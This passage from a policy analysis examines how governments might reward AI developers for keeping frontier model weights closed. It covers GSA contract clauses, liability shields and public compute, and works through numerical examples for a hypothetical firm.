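GSA's first draft of the clause, released in March 2026, was the most demanding. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required a supplier to grant an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use its AI system for any lawful government purpose, and barred the system from refusing requests because of the supplier's own discretionary policies.

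The "irrevocable" licence lasted only as long as the contract, and the supplier kept ownership of its base models. The draft did not require a supplier to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a supplier could have complied by switching off the filters on its servers and waiving its usage rules, while the refusals trained into the model remained. To remove those refusals, an agency would need the weights and the right to modify them.

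After companies objected, GSA published a milder version in June. The licence was still irrevocable but covered only the work defined in the contract or order, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). GSA also dropped the ban on refusals, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The June version expressly exempted contractors from disclosing model weights, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

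GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It gives the government a licence to use the model and confirms that contractors keep their existing technology. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause still overrides any conflicting commercial terms. A formal rulemaking will follow, so GSA could change the clause again.

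If the supplier of a closed service shuts it down, an agency with an irrevocable licence may win damages in court, but it has no model to use in the meantime. Only a copy of the weights on the government's own machines would prevent that.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's fear of depending on a supplier's policies had already caused an open conflict with Anthropic before GSA released its first draft. The Pentagon reportedly gave the company an ultimatum to allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes". In the dispute that followed, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). The law firm says the licence in the March draft reflects this dispute.

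According to Grogan, in February 2026 the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, one for defence purchasing (10 U.S.C. § 3252) and the other for information technology across the government (41 U.S.C. § 1323). Anthropic filed a legal challenge on 9 March.

Anthropic already kept its weights closed, but this did not protect its federal business. The Pentagon objected to the control that a closed developer keeps over how customers use its model. If the Pentagon rewarded firms for promising to keep their weights closed, it would help preserve the control it had just objected to.

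The dispute also makes federal contracts less attractive as a reward. A firm that agreed to keep its weights closed in return for government orders could honor the agreement and still lose those orders over an unrelated disagreement.

The threat of exclusion did not settle the matter quickly either. Anthropic, which held one of the Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million, went to court. It is hard to predict from one case how other firms would react. Anthropic was defending its usage policies, while Firm M wants to publish for commercial reasons, so M might be easier to persuade with money. Still, the episode is a reason not to assume that a large laboratory will change an important policy to keep its federal customers.

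### Delivering the weights to the government alone

The developer might resolve the conflict between what agencies want and what a closure promise requires by delivering its weights to secure government computers without publishing them. Grogan argues that a government holding the weights no longer depends on the supplier's policies, its finances or the security clearances of its staff. He presents this as a case for open-weight models, but the argument depends only on the government having the file, so it applies equally if nobody else can download it.

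Private delivery of the weights would let an agency run the model on an isolated network and keep using it during a dispute. The contract would have to provide for delivery explicitly, since a right to use a service doesn't include a right to the weights. It would also need to specify whether the agency could retrain the model and whether the agency's rights continued after the contract ended. Without continuing rights, the agency would then have to delete its copy, even if it still needed the model.

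Competition among maintenance companies is harder to preserve. The developer would have to let the agency give rival contractors access to the weights, and it would charge for the risk that a contractor copied or leaked them. The Army's choice of aircraft suggests that the Pentagon will sometimes pay a lot for such access. The Army rejected a lower bid that would have saved roughly 5% of the programme's value. AI models go out of date much faster than aircraft, however, so the contract would also have to cover the delivery of later versions, or the agency would soon be maintaining an obsolete model.

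Some benefits of open weights depend on publication. Outside researchers can't inspect a privately delivered model for flaws, and the wider community can't improve the tools around it. The government would also create more copies of a file it wants to keep out of circulation. It could limit the risk of a leak by keeping the weights at one or two well-guarded facilities, but then fewer agencies could use them.

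When the government asks a supplier to customise a model, it already buys something close to a promise to keep the weights closed. GSA's March draft required suppliers to reserve such "custom developments", which include fine-tuned models, for the government's exclusive use, treat them as confidential and get written permission before using them for anything else. Legal 500 reports that the final clause keeps the limits on distribution. At the end of the contract, the supplier must delete the fine-tuned weights unless the contracting officer directs otherwise.

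These limits apply to work the government has paid for, and the supplier still owns the underlying model. Under the March draft, Firm M could have sold a customised model to an agency and published the base model the next day. If the government extended the restriction to the base model, it would be asking M to withhold something M had built with its own money, and M would expect a price closer to its release gap than to the cost of customisation. The law may also limit an agency's freedom to impose a condition unrelated to its purchase.

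### How the preference could fail

Routine waivers would be one sign of failure. An agency with urgent work will ask for an exception if the most suitable model is open, because its contracting officers are responsible for that work, not for national policy on model weights. GSA's treatment of foreign AI shows how quickly a strict rule can soften. The March draft allowed only American AI systems. By June, contractors only had to "maximize" the use of models from American firms, according to Crowell & Moring. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the final clause keeps this weaker standard. To detect the same drift in a closure preference, the government should track how much agencies spend under waivers, since one large exception can matter more than dozens of small ones.

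The preference could also attract only firms that were already keeping their frontier weights closed. If the Pentagon's 2025 awards had required a promise to keep flagship models closed, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all have signed without changing their plans, and the programme would have looked successful. A better measure than the number of signatures would be how many signatories had been preparing to publish a covered model, and how much of the contract money went to them.

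Open models could reach agencies through integrators such as Palantir, which combine other firms' models with their own software. If Firm M publishes its weights, an integrator can download them, build a product and sell it to the Pentagon. M has no government contract to lose. It may even benefit, because the product advertises its model and increases demand for M's other products.

The government could close this route by applying the condition to the model instead of the seller, so that no contractor could supply a covered model whose weights were public. GSA met strong resistance when it tried to extend other obligations along the same supply chain. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Nvidia objected to placing duties on publishers that might never handle government data, and Palantir objected to being held responsible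 for models it did not control. Some companies warned that they might look for government contracts outside GSA. The final clause applies its requirements only to subcontractors that handle government data, so they do not cover a developer that only publishes weights.

A ban on the model itself would not need the publisher's cooperation, and contractors could check fairly easily whether the weights were public. But the ban would take effect only after the release the government wanted to prevent. Federal agencies would then lose a useful tool, while everyone else, including foreign governments and criminals, could keep using it. A company that expected few federal sales would publish anyway.

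## Liability protection as the reward

A firm that sells little to the federal government may still fear lawsuits. One disaster involving its model could cost it more than it earns in several years. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by limiting the firm's liability, which requires no spending up front. People harmed by AI would bear much of the cost because they would lose some of their right to compensation.

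### How a victim can sue over a closed model

Victims would usually sue under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongly cause. In the United States, tort law is mainly state law, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains, so the rules vary by state.

In a negligence claim, the victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Suppose a criminal uses a closed model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital might argue that a careful developer would have noticed the criminal's requests and closed the account. To prove this, it would need the developer's logs, test results and internal messages. A court can order the developer to hand these over, but that process is slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit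 that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, overstates the difficulty when it calls this an impossible burden because the evidence is locked inside a few laboratories.

A product liability claim is about the product rather than the developer's conduct. The hospital would have to show a manufacturing fault, a design whose risks outweigh its benefits, or inadequate warnings. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product at all. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenage user's suicide, but this was an early ruling in a single case.

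A developer facing either kind of claim can argue that the criminal caused the harm. That defense may fail if the court finds the crime was foreseeable, and developers publish long reports on how criminals might misuse their models. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

### When a stranger has modified the weights

If the criminal used an open-weight model, the hospital may never find out whose model it was. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers of such models can't trace misuse to its source. Open models are also often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Even if investigators identify the original model, several people may have altered it since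 its release.

If someone has trained away a model's refusals, the developer can argue in its defence that its own product was safe and that the modifier created a dangerous one. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023) predicted that if a terrorist started a pandemic with the help of a retrained model, the European rules then being negotiated would make the unknown person who retrained it liable, but probably not the original developer. In an American court, however, the victim could reply that publishing the weights was itself careless, because the whole field knows how easily users remove refusals.

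The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would let a developer escape liability only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. This defense would not cover alterations that the developer should have known the release would enable.

Suing someone who modifies a model is realistic only if they are a business. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract between the original developer and a company adapting its model can affect which of them bears the risk. Gomes (2026) writes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that Europe's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies that deploy modified models liable. But he concedes that liability does little about non-commercial misuse, and an anonymous criminal has signed no contract and probably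 couldn't pay for the damage.

### How liability can favour release

Suppose Firm M, the hypothetical developer with a release gap of $400 million, risks one accident that would cause $20 billion of harm. The accident is twice as likely if M publishes the weights, but investigators are then much less likely to trace it to M. If they do trace it, M pays for all the harm. All the figures are assumed.

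| | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the accident | 0.5% | 1% |
| Expected harm | $100 million | $200 million |
| Chance that investigators trace it to M | 80% | 30% |
| Expected cost to M | $80 million | $60 million |
| Expected harm without compensation | $20 million | $140 million |

Publishing the weights doubles the expected harm but saves M $20 million in expected legal costs. This saving depends on the chance of tracing the accident. If that chance were above 40% for the open model, publishing the weights would cost M more than keeping them closed. Liability law can therefore favour release, but it doesn't necessarily do so, and nobody has measured these chances for real models.

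Immunity that applied only while M kept its weights closed would be worth $80 million to M. If M's earlier valuations already include its legal risks, immunity would raise the value of closure from $500 million to $580 million and reduce the release gap to $320 million. M would still publish its weights unless the government added another benefit worth at least that much.

A start-up would value the same immunity less, because it can't pay out more than it has. If a firm had only $5 billion, its expected cost with closed weights would be $20 million, so immunity would be worth at most that much. Reflection and Thinking Machines, whose decisions a government might most want to change, are closer to this position than Meta or Nvidia.

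A government could instead remove the legal advantage of release by making publishers more liable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), another model bill, would make a frontier developer that published weights strictly liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe the weights led to within five years, including through modified versions. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault.

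If such a law raised M's chance of paying for an open-model accident from 30% to 80%, and left the closed figure unchanged, the expected cost of publication would be $160 million. That would cut M's release gap by $100 million, more than immunity would, and victims would gain rights instead of losing them. However, 80% is optimistic because the bill would not help investigators identify the model behind an attack. It would also apply only to developers that had used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run, which ChinaTalk's estimate suggests would exclude the Chinese developers.

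### Forms of protection

Besides granting full immunity, a government can protect a developer by capping damages or giving it an advantage at trial. Under a presumption of reasonable care, the court assumes the developer was careful unless the victim proves otherwise. An affirmative defence lets the developer avoid liability by proving that it met certain conditions, even if the victim has proved the rest of the case. A government can also offer an indemnity, under which the developer remains liable but the government reimburses it.

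The table shows what each form of liability protection would be worth to M with closed weights, assuming that the presumption would save M from paying in half of the traced cases and the affirmative defence in a quarter.

| Protection | Value to M | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | $80 million | The victims |
| Damages cap of $5 billion | $60 million | The victims, above the cap |
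| Presumption of reasonable care | $40 million | The victims, if they can't disprove care |
| Affirmative defence | $20 million | The victims, if M proves its defence |
| Government indemnity | $80 million | Taxpayers |

A judge can dismiss a claim against an immune developer at the start, while a case involving a presumption or an affirmative defence may have to go to trial. Immunity would therefore also save M more in lawyers' fees. An indemnity is best for victims, but it could cost the treasury $20 billion.

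### The SAFETY Act of 2002

Congress passed the SAFETY Act after the attacks of September 2001 because it feared that companies would not sell security technology if one failure during a terrorist attack could ruin them. Companies apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for protection, and DHS's *Benefits To Your Company* describes two main levels. "Designation" limits a company's liability to the amount of insurance that DHS requires it to carry. It also rules out punitive damages and moves all claims to federal court. "Certification" adds the government contractor defence, which can defeat a claim entirely.

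The protection applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security declares the event an act of terrorism. A similar law for AI would require an official to decide whether an event qualified, perhaps after an attack whose origin was unclear. Firms would value the protection less if they thought that decision might depend on politics.

The Government Technology & Services Coalition's *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012) lists criteria for designation, including a "substantial likelihood" that the company won't deploy the technology without protection. This criterion would be useful for promises to keep weights closed because it tests whether protection changes what the company does. An AI firm would have to show a substantial likelihood that, without protection, it would publish its weights. M could show this, but a firm that has only ever sold access to its models could not.

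DHS has approved at least 1,000 products under the act, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*. Recent entries in DHS's *Approved Technologies* include the security programme at the Wrigley Field baseball stadium, explosive-detection dogs and software that uses deep learning to spot guns in video. Most approvals are for security services and equipment, which existed long before the applicants sought protection. That raises doubts about how strictly DHS applies its additionality test.

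No court had tested the SAFETY Act's protections as of 2015, according to Inside Government Contracts (2015). The first test came in 2018, when the hotel company MGM sued victims of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas to establish that it wasn't liable. MGM argued that the act covered it because it had hired a security contractor with SAFETY Act certification, according to ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law to sue Las Vegas mass shooting victims*. The Secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and a lawyer the journal interviewed thought MGM was wrong. More than 4,400 people had brought claims, and MGM settled nearly all of them, as its law firm recounts in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*. The settlement left MGM's argument undecided.

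### Nuclear operators and data breaches

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of nuclear plant operators but offers victims more in return. Private companies would not build plants without the limit, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Under the current rules, an operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and the act commits Congress to consider further compensation.

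After a serious release of radiation, operators also have to give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't need to prove negligence. This makes compensation easier to get, but victims can't recover more than the pool holds. The Energy Department separately indemnifies its own nuclear contractors.

Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, well within the first layer. That layer therefore works for a moderate accident, but the rest of the scheme is untested because the operators' shared pool has never had to pay. An AI version would also have fewer contributors. If five frontier developers each owed up to $1 billion after an accident at any one of them, the pool would provide at most $5 billion.

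Some states protect businesses against lawsuits over stolen data. Ohio started in 2018 with an affirmative defence for any business whose written security programme follows a recognised standard, such as the federal government's cybersecurity framework. Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut shields compliant businesses only from punitive damages, and in 2025 Texas did the same for companies with fewer than 250 employees.

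These laws cost little to administer because nobody has to certify the business in advance. If a victim sues, the business has to prove in court that it followed the standard. Published rulings on the Ohio defence are hard to find, so it's unclear whether the law has improved security. No comparable standard exists yet for frontier AI models, so judges would have to decide what the developer should have done.

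### Proposals for AI developers

Senator Cynthia Lummis's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* would give developers immunity when a licensed professional uses their AI to serve a client, such as when a doctor uses it to read a scan. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the model's training data, testing and limitations, and a specification that includes the standing instructions given to the model. The immunity does not cover recklessness. A developer can also lose it by failing to update the documents within 30 days of discovering an important new fault, if that failure causes harm.

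The RISE Act would not help M much, because M's greatest legal risk comes from use by criminals rather than by doctors. The Act also treats open and closed models alike. But its structure could suit a promise to keep weights closed, because the immunity lasts only while the developer meets the conditions. An American Institute of Physics tracker lists no cosponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction (AIP, 2025).

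An Illinois bill, SB 3444, covers the disasters that the RISE Act leaves out. PPC Land (2026) reports that it would protect a frontier developer from liability if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published the required safety reports. According to Quartz (2026), the harms covered include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, $1 billion in property damage, and a criminal's use of AI to develop a biological or nuclear weapon. OpenAI supported the bill. Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that it was unlikely to pass, and Anthropic supported a rival bill that would require safety plans and incident reports.

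The reported conditions of SB 3444 don't mention weights, so M could publish its model and still claim immunity, unless a court found the publication reckless. M would save $80 million if it stayed closed and $60 million if it published, so its release gap would fall by only $20 million. The government would also have given up a protection it could have offered in exchange for closure. A state that wants to use immunity to reward closure should therefore avoid granting it to everyone first.

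California's SB 813 originally included liability protection for AI developers but later lost it. In early 2025 Pillsbury, a law firm, described the bill as giving an affirmative defence to developers certified by approved private organisations. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes a text that instead created a presumption of reasonable care if the model was certified at the time of the injury. The newsletter Hyperdimensional set out a more generous version, in which certified developers would pass a yearly audit and be protected from all tort liability in the state. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, a group backing SB 813, planned to change the type of legal protection and try again in 2026.

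The version the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains no liability shield, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, and no developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can offer the audit as evidence of care, but it doesn't create a presumption that the victim must overcome. The law could still help a future closure agreement by creating a supply of qualified auditors.

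The Manhattan Institute's proposal would instead reward openness, by giving laboratories antitrust protection in exchange for regular open releases. The institute argues that businesses build on Chinese models because American open releases are one-off events they can't plan around. Under this proposal, people harmed by a released model could still sue the laboratory that published it.

If Congress adopted this proposal and also offered tort immunity for closure, the two rewards would work against each other. If M valued the antitrust protection at $100 million, immunity would reduce its release gap from $400 million to $320 million, and the antitrust protection would then raise it to $420 million.

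### Whether protection would make developers careless

Fear of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to test its models and watch for misuse. With immunity, M might cut its monitoring staff. If that doubled the chance of an accident with the closed model to 1%, the expected harm would rise to $200 million, the same as if M had published the weights, and the victims would receive nothing. M would still have other reasons to be careful, including its reputation and its customers' trust, but these reasons already exist, and few people think they make liability unnecessary.

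Even if developers remained just as careful, the effect on victims would depend on which firms received immunity. If M publishes its weights, $140 million of expected harm goes uncompensated. If immunity, together with other benefits, persuades M to stay closed, uncompensated harm falls to $100 million, so victims as a group are better off. For each of the four firms that would have stayed closed anyway, immunity raises uncompensated harm from $20 million to $100 million. Giving all five firms immunity would reduce total expected harm by $100 million but increase uncompensated harm by $280 million.

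Supporters of safe harbors reply that protection can depend on continued care. M could lose it if an auditor found that it had stopped monitoring use or left its weights poorly protected. The auditor would have to be independent, and the agreement could use SB 813's rule that a designated auditor can't accept payment that depends on the result. A yearly audit might miss a lot at a firm that releases several models a year, so the agreement should require another audit after any major change.

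M should also have to keep its logs. A closed model's logs help investigators trace an attack, but a developer that fears lawsuits has a reason to store as few as possible. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require developers to keep such records for at least six years, and would let a court assume that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case.

Insurance can ensure that victims receive some compensation. Suppose the government caps M's liability at $5 billion and requires it to insure that amount. If the insurer charges twice its expected loss of $20 million, M pays $40 million for protection from an expected cost of $80 million. The reward is then worth $40 million, a tenth of M's release gap. After a $20 billion accident that investigators traced to M, victims would receive a quarter of their losses. Raising the cap would increase their compensation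 but make the bargain less attractive to M.

M might not find an insurer at that price. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, but that insurers are adding exclusions as losses mount. An insured developer may also take more risks because the insurer pays for the losses. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns of this problem when liability doesn't depend on verified safety measures. Charging more for poor safeguards would help, but the insurer would need to know how dangerous the model was, and it has no history of catastrophic AI claims to estimate this from.

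A shared liability pool like the one for nuclear operators would give AI developers a reason to watch one another, because each would have to pay for the others' accidents. Members would also need to share information about safety and security with their rivals, so Congress could give them the antitrust protection they want, on condition that they keep their frontier weights closed.

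## Public compute, power and building sites as the reward

A developer needs computing power every day, whereas legal immunity helps it only if someone sues. A government can give a firm time on public machines, which saves the firm the cost of renting chips. The government can also help a new data centre get electricity, mainly by speeding up its connection to the grid, and provide land for the building with faster permits.

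### What a large training run costs

A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked executive order of 2023, shows roughly what free machine time is worth. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but it might average 4×10¹⁴ in a large run because it spends part of the time waiting for data. The run therefore takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴) = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million. This includes electricity but not staff, data or the experiments before the final run.

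If Firm M had to keep its weights closed to receive this machine time, its release gap would fall from $400 million to $261 million, and M would still publish. Adding the legal immunity, worth $80 million, would reduce the gap to $181 million. Three free runs, worth $417 million, would close the gap on their own, but only if M would otherwise have paid for all three. M would value free chips much less if it already had idle ones.

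### American programmes

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it, but companies supply much of the computing. NSF lists $24 million in computing from Nvidia and $20 million in credits from Microsoft. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), NAIRR started as a pilot in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. NSF has now awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it.

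UIDP, an association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment in the pilot at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. Even if NSF had spent its $30 million in a single year, the combined $110 million would not have paid for one training run of 10²⁶ operations.

The NAIRR Pilot's first call for proposals required that "all project results must be open and publishable". Researchers who expected to produce commercial intellectual property had to make separate arrangements with the machine's operator. A team could perhaps have met the rule by publishing a paper while keeping its weights closed. A later call favoured open models more directly by listing the creation of open-source foundation models as a focus area, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. It also admitted start-ups and small businesses that had federal grants.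 Requiring recipients to keep their weights closed would reverse these terms.

The terms of the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI, would better suit a promise to keep weights closed. The order that created it, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), directs the department to provide computers capable of large-scale model training. The department must also vet users and write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets, and the order imposes no duty to publish.

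Genesis is also much larger than NAIRR. Twenty agencies have joined with commitments of more than $5 billion, though that money also pays for test beds, data and other research (FedScoop, *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*, 2026). Individual awards are small, averaging about $1 million. The Energy Department offered $293 million in one funding round and announced 278 team awards in the summer of 2026. More companies took part in those teams than universities, national laboratories or non-profits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026).

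The largest firms give computing power to Genesis. In October 2026, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. Nvidia's share was $1 billion. An offer of $139 million in machine time, the cost of the run, would return to Nvidia about a seventh of its own contribution.

The Department of Energy (2026) also runs a programme that rewards openness, the Genesis Open Models Initiative. It launched the initiative in August 2026 to produce open-weight models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1, which it is developing with the American start-up Arcee. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* gives reasons for open weights much like those of other federal buyers, such as not depending on an outside service.

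The department could run this initiative alongside a closure programme if the promise to keep weights closed covered only frontier models. Arcee's largest model has 400 billion parameters, about half as many as Meta's Muse Spark Open. But the initiative also covers biology, where a model can be dangerous without being near the frontier. The department would need to apply the same biological tests in both programmes. Otherwise, it could reward one firm for withholding a capability while helping another publish it.

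The nearest American programme for land is the department's plan to host private data centres. In July 2025 it chose sites at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. An executive order that month directed agencies to speed up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts (MW) of new power.

A land lease does not require a tenant to publish its research, so a condition that the tenant keep its model weights closed would not reverse an existing openness rule. There is also a precedent for attaching conditions about models to the use of federal land. An order that President Biden signed in January 2025 would have required developers on federal sites to cooperate with government evaluations of models they built there. President Trump revoked the order six months later.

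### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers and some smaller companies time on national supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and in 2025 the government promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030. UK Research and Innovation, the public funding body that manages access, generally expects articles from research it funds to be free to read. That policy covers papers, so a firm could comply and keep its weights closed.

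By late 2025, the European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", centres built around public supercomputers where start-ups and small companies can get free machine time and technical help. The EU also plans "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies with ordinary access can develop commercial products without making them open, but European competitions have sometimes expected some openness in return. In 2024, four companies won a share of 8 million chip-hours in the Large AI Grand Challenge and were expected either to release their models under an open licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings.

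### How public machines compare with private ones

Epoch AI ranks data centres by the electrical power available to their computing hardware. In September 2026, the largest in operation was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 MW. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken it with about 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Aurora, one of the Department of Energy's largest supercomputers, draws about 39 MW. Epoch's estimates can be off by a factor of 1.4 or more, which is small compared with the more than twentyfold difference in power between Aurora and either site.

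The department is also working with Oracle and Nvidia on a much larger machine, Solstice, which Nvidia has said will have 100,000 of its newer Blackwell chips. The table shows how far several resources would go towards the run of 10²⁶ operations. It treats every chip as an H100 averaging 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, which understates Solstice's speed, and assumes that the run uses the whole machine.

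| Resource | Size | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR | 1 million chip-hours | 1.4% of the run |
| Isambard-AI | 5,448 chips | The whole run in about 17 months |
| Solstice, as planned | 100,000 chips | The whole run in about a month |
| Colossus 2 | Equivalent to 1.4 million H100s | The whole run in about two days |

NSF announced the Voltage Park gift. The Colossus 2 figure is a projection from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Two days is a theoretical minimum, because coordinating so many chips uses up some of their computing time.

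Most public machines would take too long to train a frontier model, and a government that gave Solstice to one company for a month would have to turn its scientists away. Public machines may also fall further behind. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, expects her agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful equipment and wants to give researchers broad access to the next level down, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*.

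### Which firms want machine time and which want power

Computing time is most useful to a university spin-off or a young company without a data centre. NAIRR already accepts some start-ups, and its resources are large enough for experiments and for fine-tuning existing models. Better-funded start-ups need more than that. Reflection, for example, raised $2 billion in one round in 2025, and a single run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost about 7% of that. A grant covering the run would have helped, but Reflection could probably have paid for it itself.

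Meta and the other large developers have their own chips but struggle to find sites with enough power to run more of them. Cheaper electricity would not help much. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the training run uses about 97 million kilowatt-hours. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $7 million, or 5% of the run's total cost.

Getting electricity sooner could be worth far more. A supply of 1,000 MW could run about 714,000 of these chips and bring in roughly $1 billion a month at $2 an hour each. If a quarter of that is profit, each month saved is worth about $260 million, and two months would more than cover M's release gap. This estimate overstates the benefit for a firm that could rent chips elsewhere while it waited, but it shows why a permit that costs the treasury very little might persuade a large developer when a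 free training run would not.

Some of the largest developers don't want to wait for the grid. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the biggest projects proposed in 2025 were campuses whose developers plan to build and run their own off-grid power supply. These firms would value permits for power plants more than a grid connection. For firms that use the grid, American utilities and regional operators handle most connections, under state and federal regulators. The White House therefore can't simply promise a company a place at the front of the queue, and moving one company forward makes others wait longer.

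Offering power and permits to every developer would mostly reward firms that would keep their weights closed anyway. The five largest data centres on Epoch's list of planned sites belong to or serve Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Of the four American firms most likely to publish a frontier model's weights (Meta, Nvidia, Reflection and Thinking Machines), only Meta is on the list. The government could offer faster permits to Meta alone, in return for a promise to keep the weights of any future frontier model closed. But Meta's rivals would object, and Meta already keeps its strongest models closed without such help.

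A data centre also lasts much longer than a useful promise to keep weights closed. If Meta got a permit in return for keeping its weights closed for one year, it would still have the site decades later. The government could ask for a promise covering several generations of models, but it could hardly shut down a working data centre if Meta later broke it.

### When to hand over the machine time

A firm uses computing time for training before it has a model to publish. Once M has trained its model, it has saved $139 million whether it publishes or not, so the saving no longer affects its decision. Requiring a firm to repay the money after a breach would help, provided the firm still had the money.

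Suppose a start-up has a release gap of $100 million and the government offers it $139 million of computing time, with no duty to repay. The start-up will keep its weights closed only if, when training ends, it still expects to receive at least $100 million.

| Schedule | Still to come when training ends | Start-up's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Everything during training | $0 | Publish |
| Four equal stages, the last after training | $35 million | Publish |
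| $39 million during training, $100 million after | $100 million | Keep closed |
| Everything after training | $139 million | Keep closed |

Allocation in stages lets the government stop if the firm neglects security or early tests show dangerous capabilities, which limits its losses on a bad project. In the four-stage example, however, too little remains at the end to influence the decision to publish the weights. Paying afterwards solves that problem, but the start-up must then finance its first run another way. The government could pay for one run in advance and promise a second in return for keeping the weights closed, at a total cost of $278 million.

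The later reward could be computing time for serving customers instead of training. A firm that keeps its weights closed needs chips to answer every customer's request, whereas a firm that publishes its weights can leave other companies to supply the chips. A start-up may therefore publish partly because it can't afford to serve many customers itself. Computing time would make staying closed more profitable, and the government could supply it monthly for as long as the promise lasted. Research supercomputers are poorly suited to running a commercial service, so credits with a private cloud company would work better.

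Monthly credits also lose their influence as the term goes on. If the government spreads $139 million evenly over a year, only about $35 million remains after nine months. The start-up's gain from publishing will probably shrink too, as open models catch up with its own, but it may not shrink as quickly.

Subsidizing training could add to the risk the government wants to reduce. If a start-up uses public compute to reach the frontier and then publishes its weights, the government has funded a dangerous open model that might not otherwise have existed. This is a good reason to give the reward after training, or to support only firms that could finance a frontier model anyway, even though those firms need the help least.

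### Whether public resources should yield public results

Taxpayers who fund a training run could reasonably object if they then had to pay the developer to use the model. Researchers would also be unable to check the developer's claims by examining the weights. At the Department of Energy's laboratories, outside users who publish their results usually use the facilities free, while those who keep their results private generally pay the full cost. Giving a firm free computing time in return for keeping its weights closed would reverse this arrangement, because the firm would pay nothing on condition that it withheld its main result.

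Supporters of closure can reply that the public benefits when closed weights prevent attacks. This is persuasive if tests show that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but much less so if the model is merely expensive. The government could also ask the firm to publish its methods and safety tests, give universities free access to the service, and release the weights when its promise to keep them closed ended. Those terms would return a good deal to the public, but a laboratory that needs to keep using one version of a model for years would still need a copy of the weights.

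Another reply is that public computing already supports private results. The Genesis order provides for trade secrets, and NAIRR's first call allowed for commercial work. But these exceptions let companies protect their work while contributing to public research, whereas a closure reward would give them public resources specifically for withholding it.

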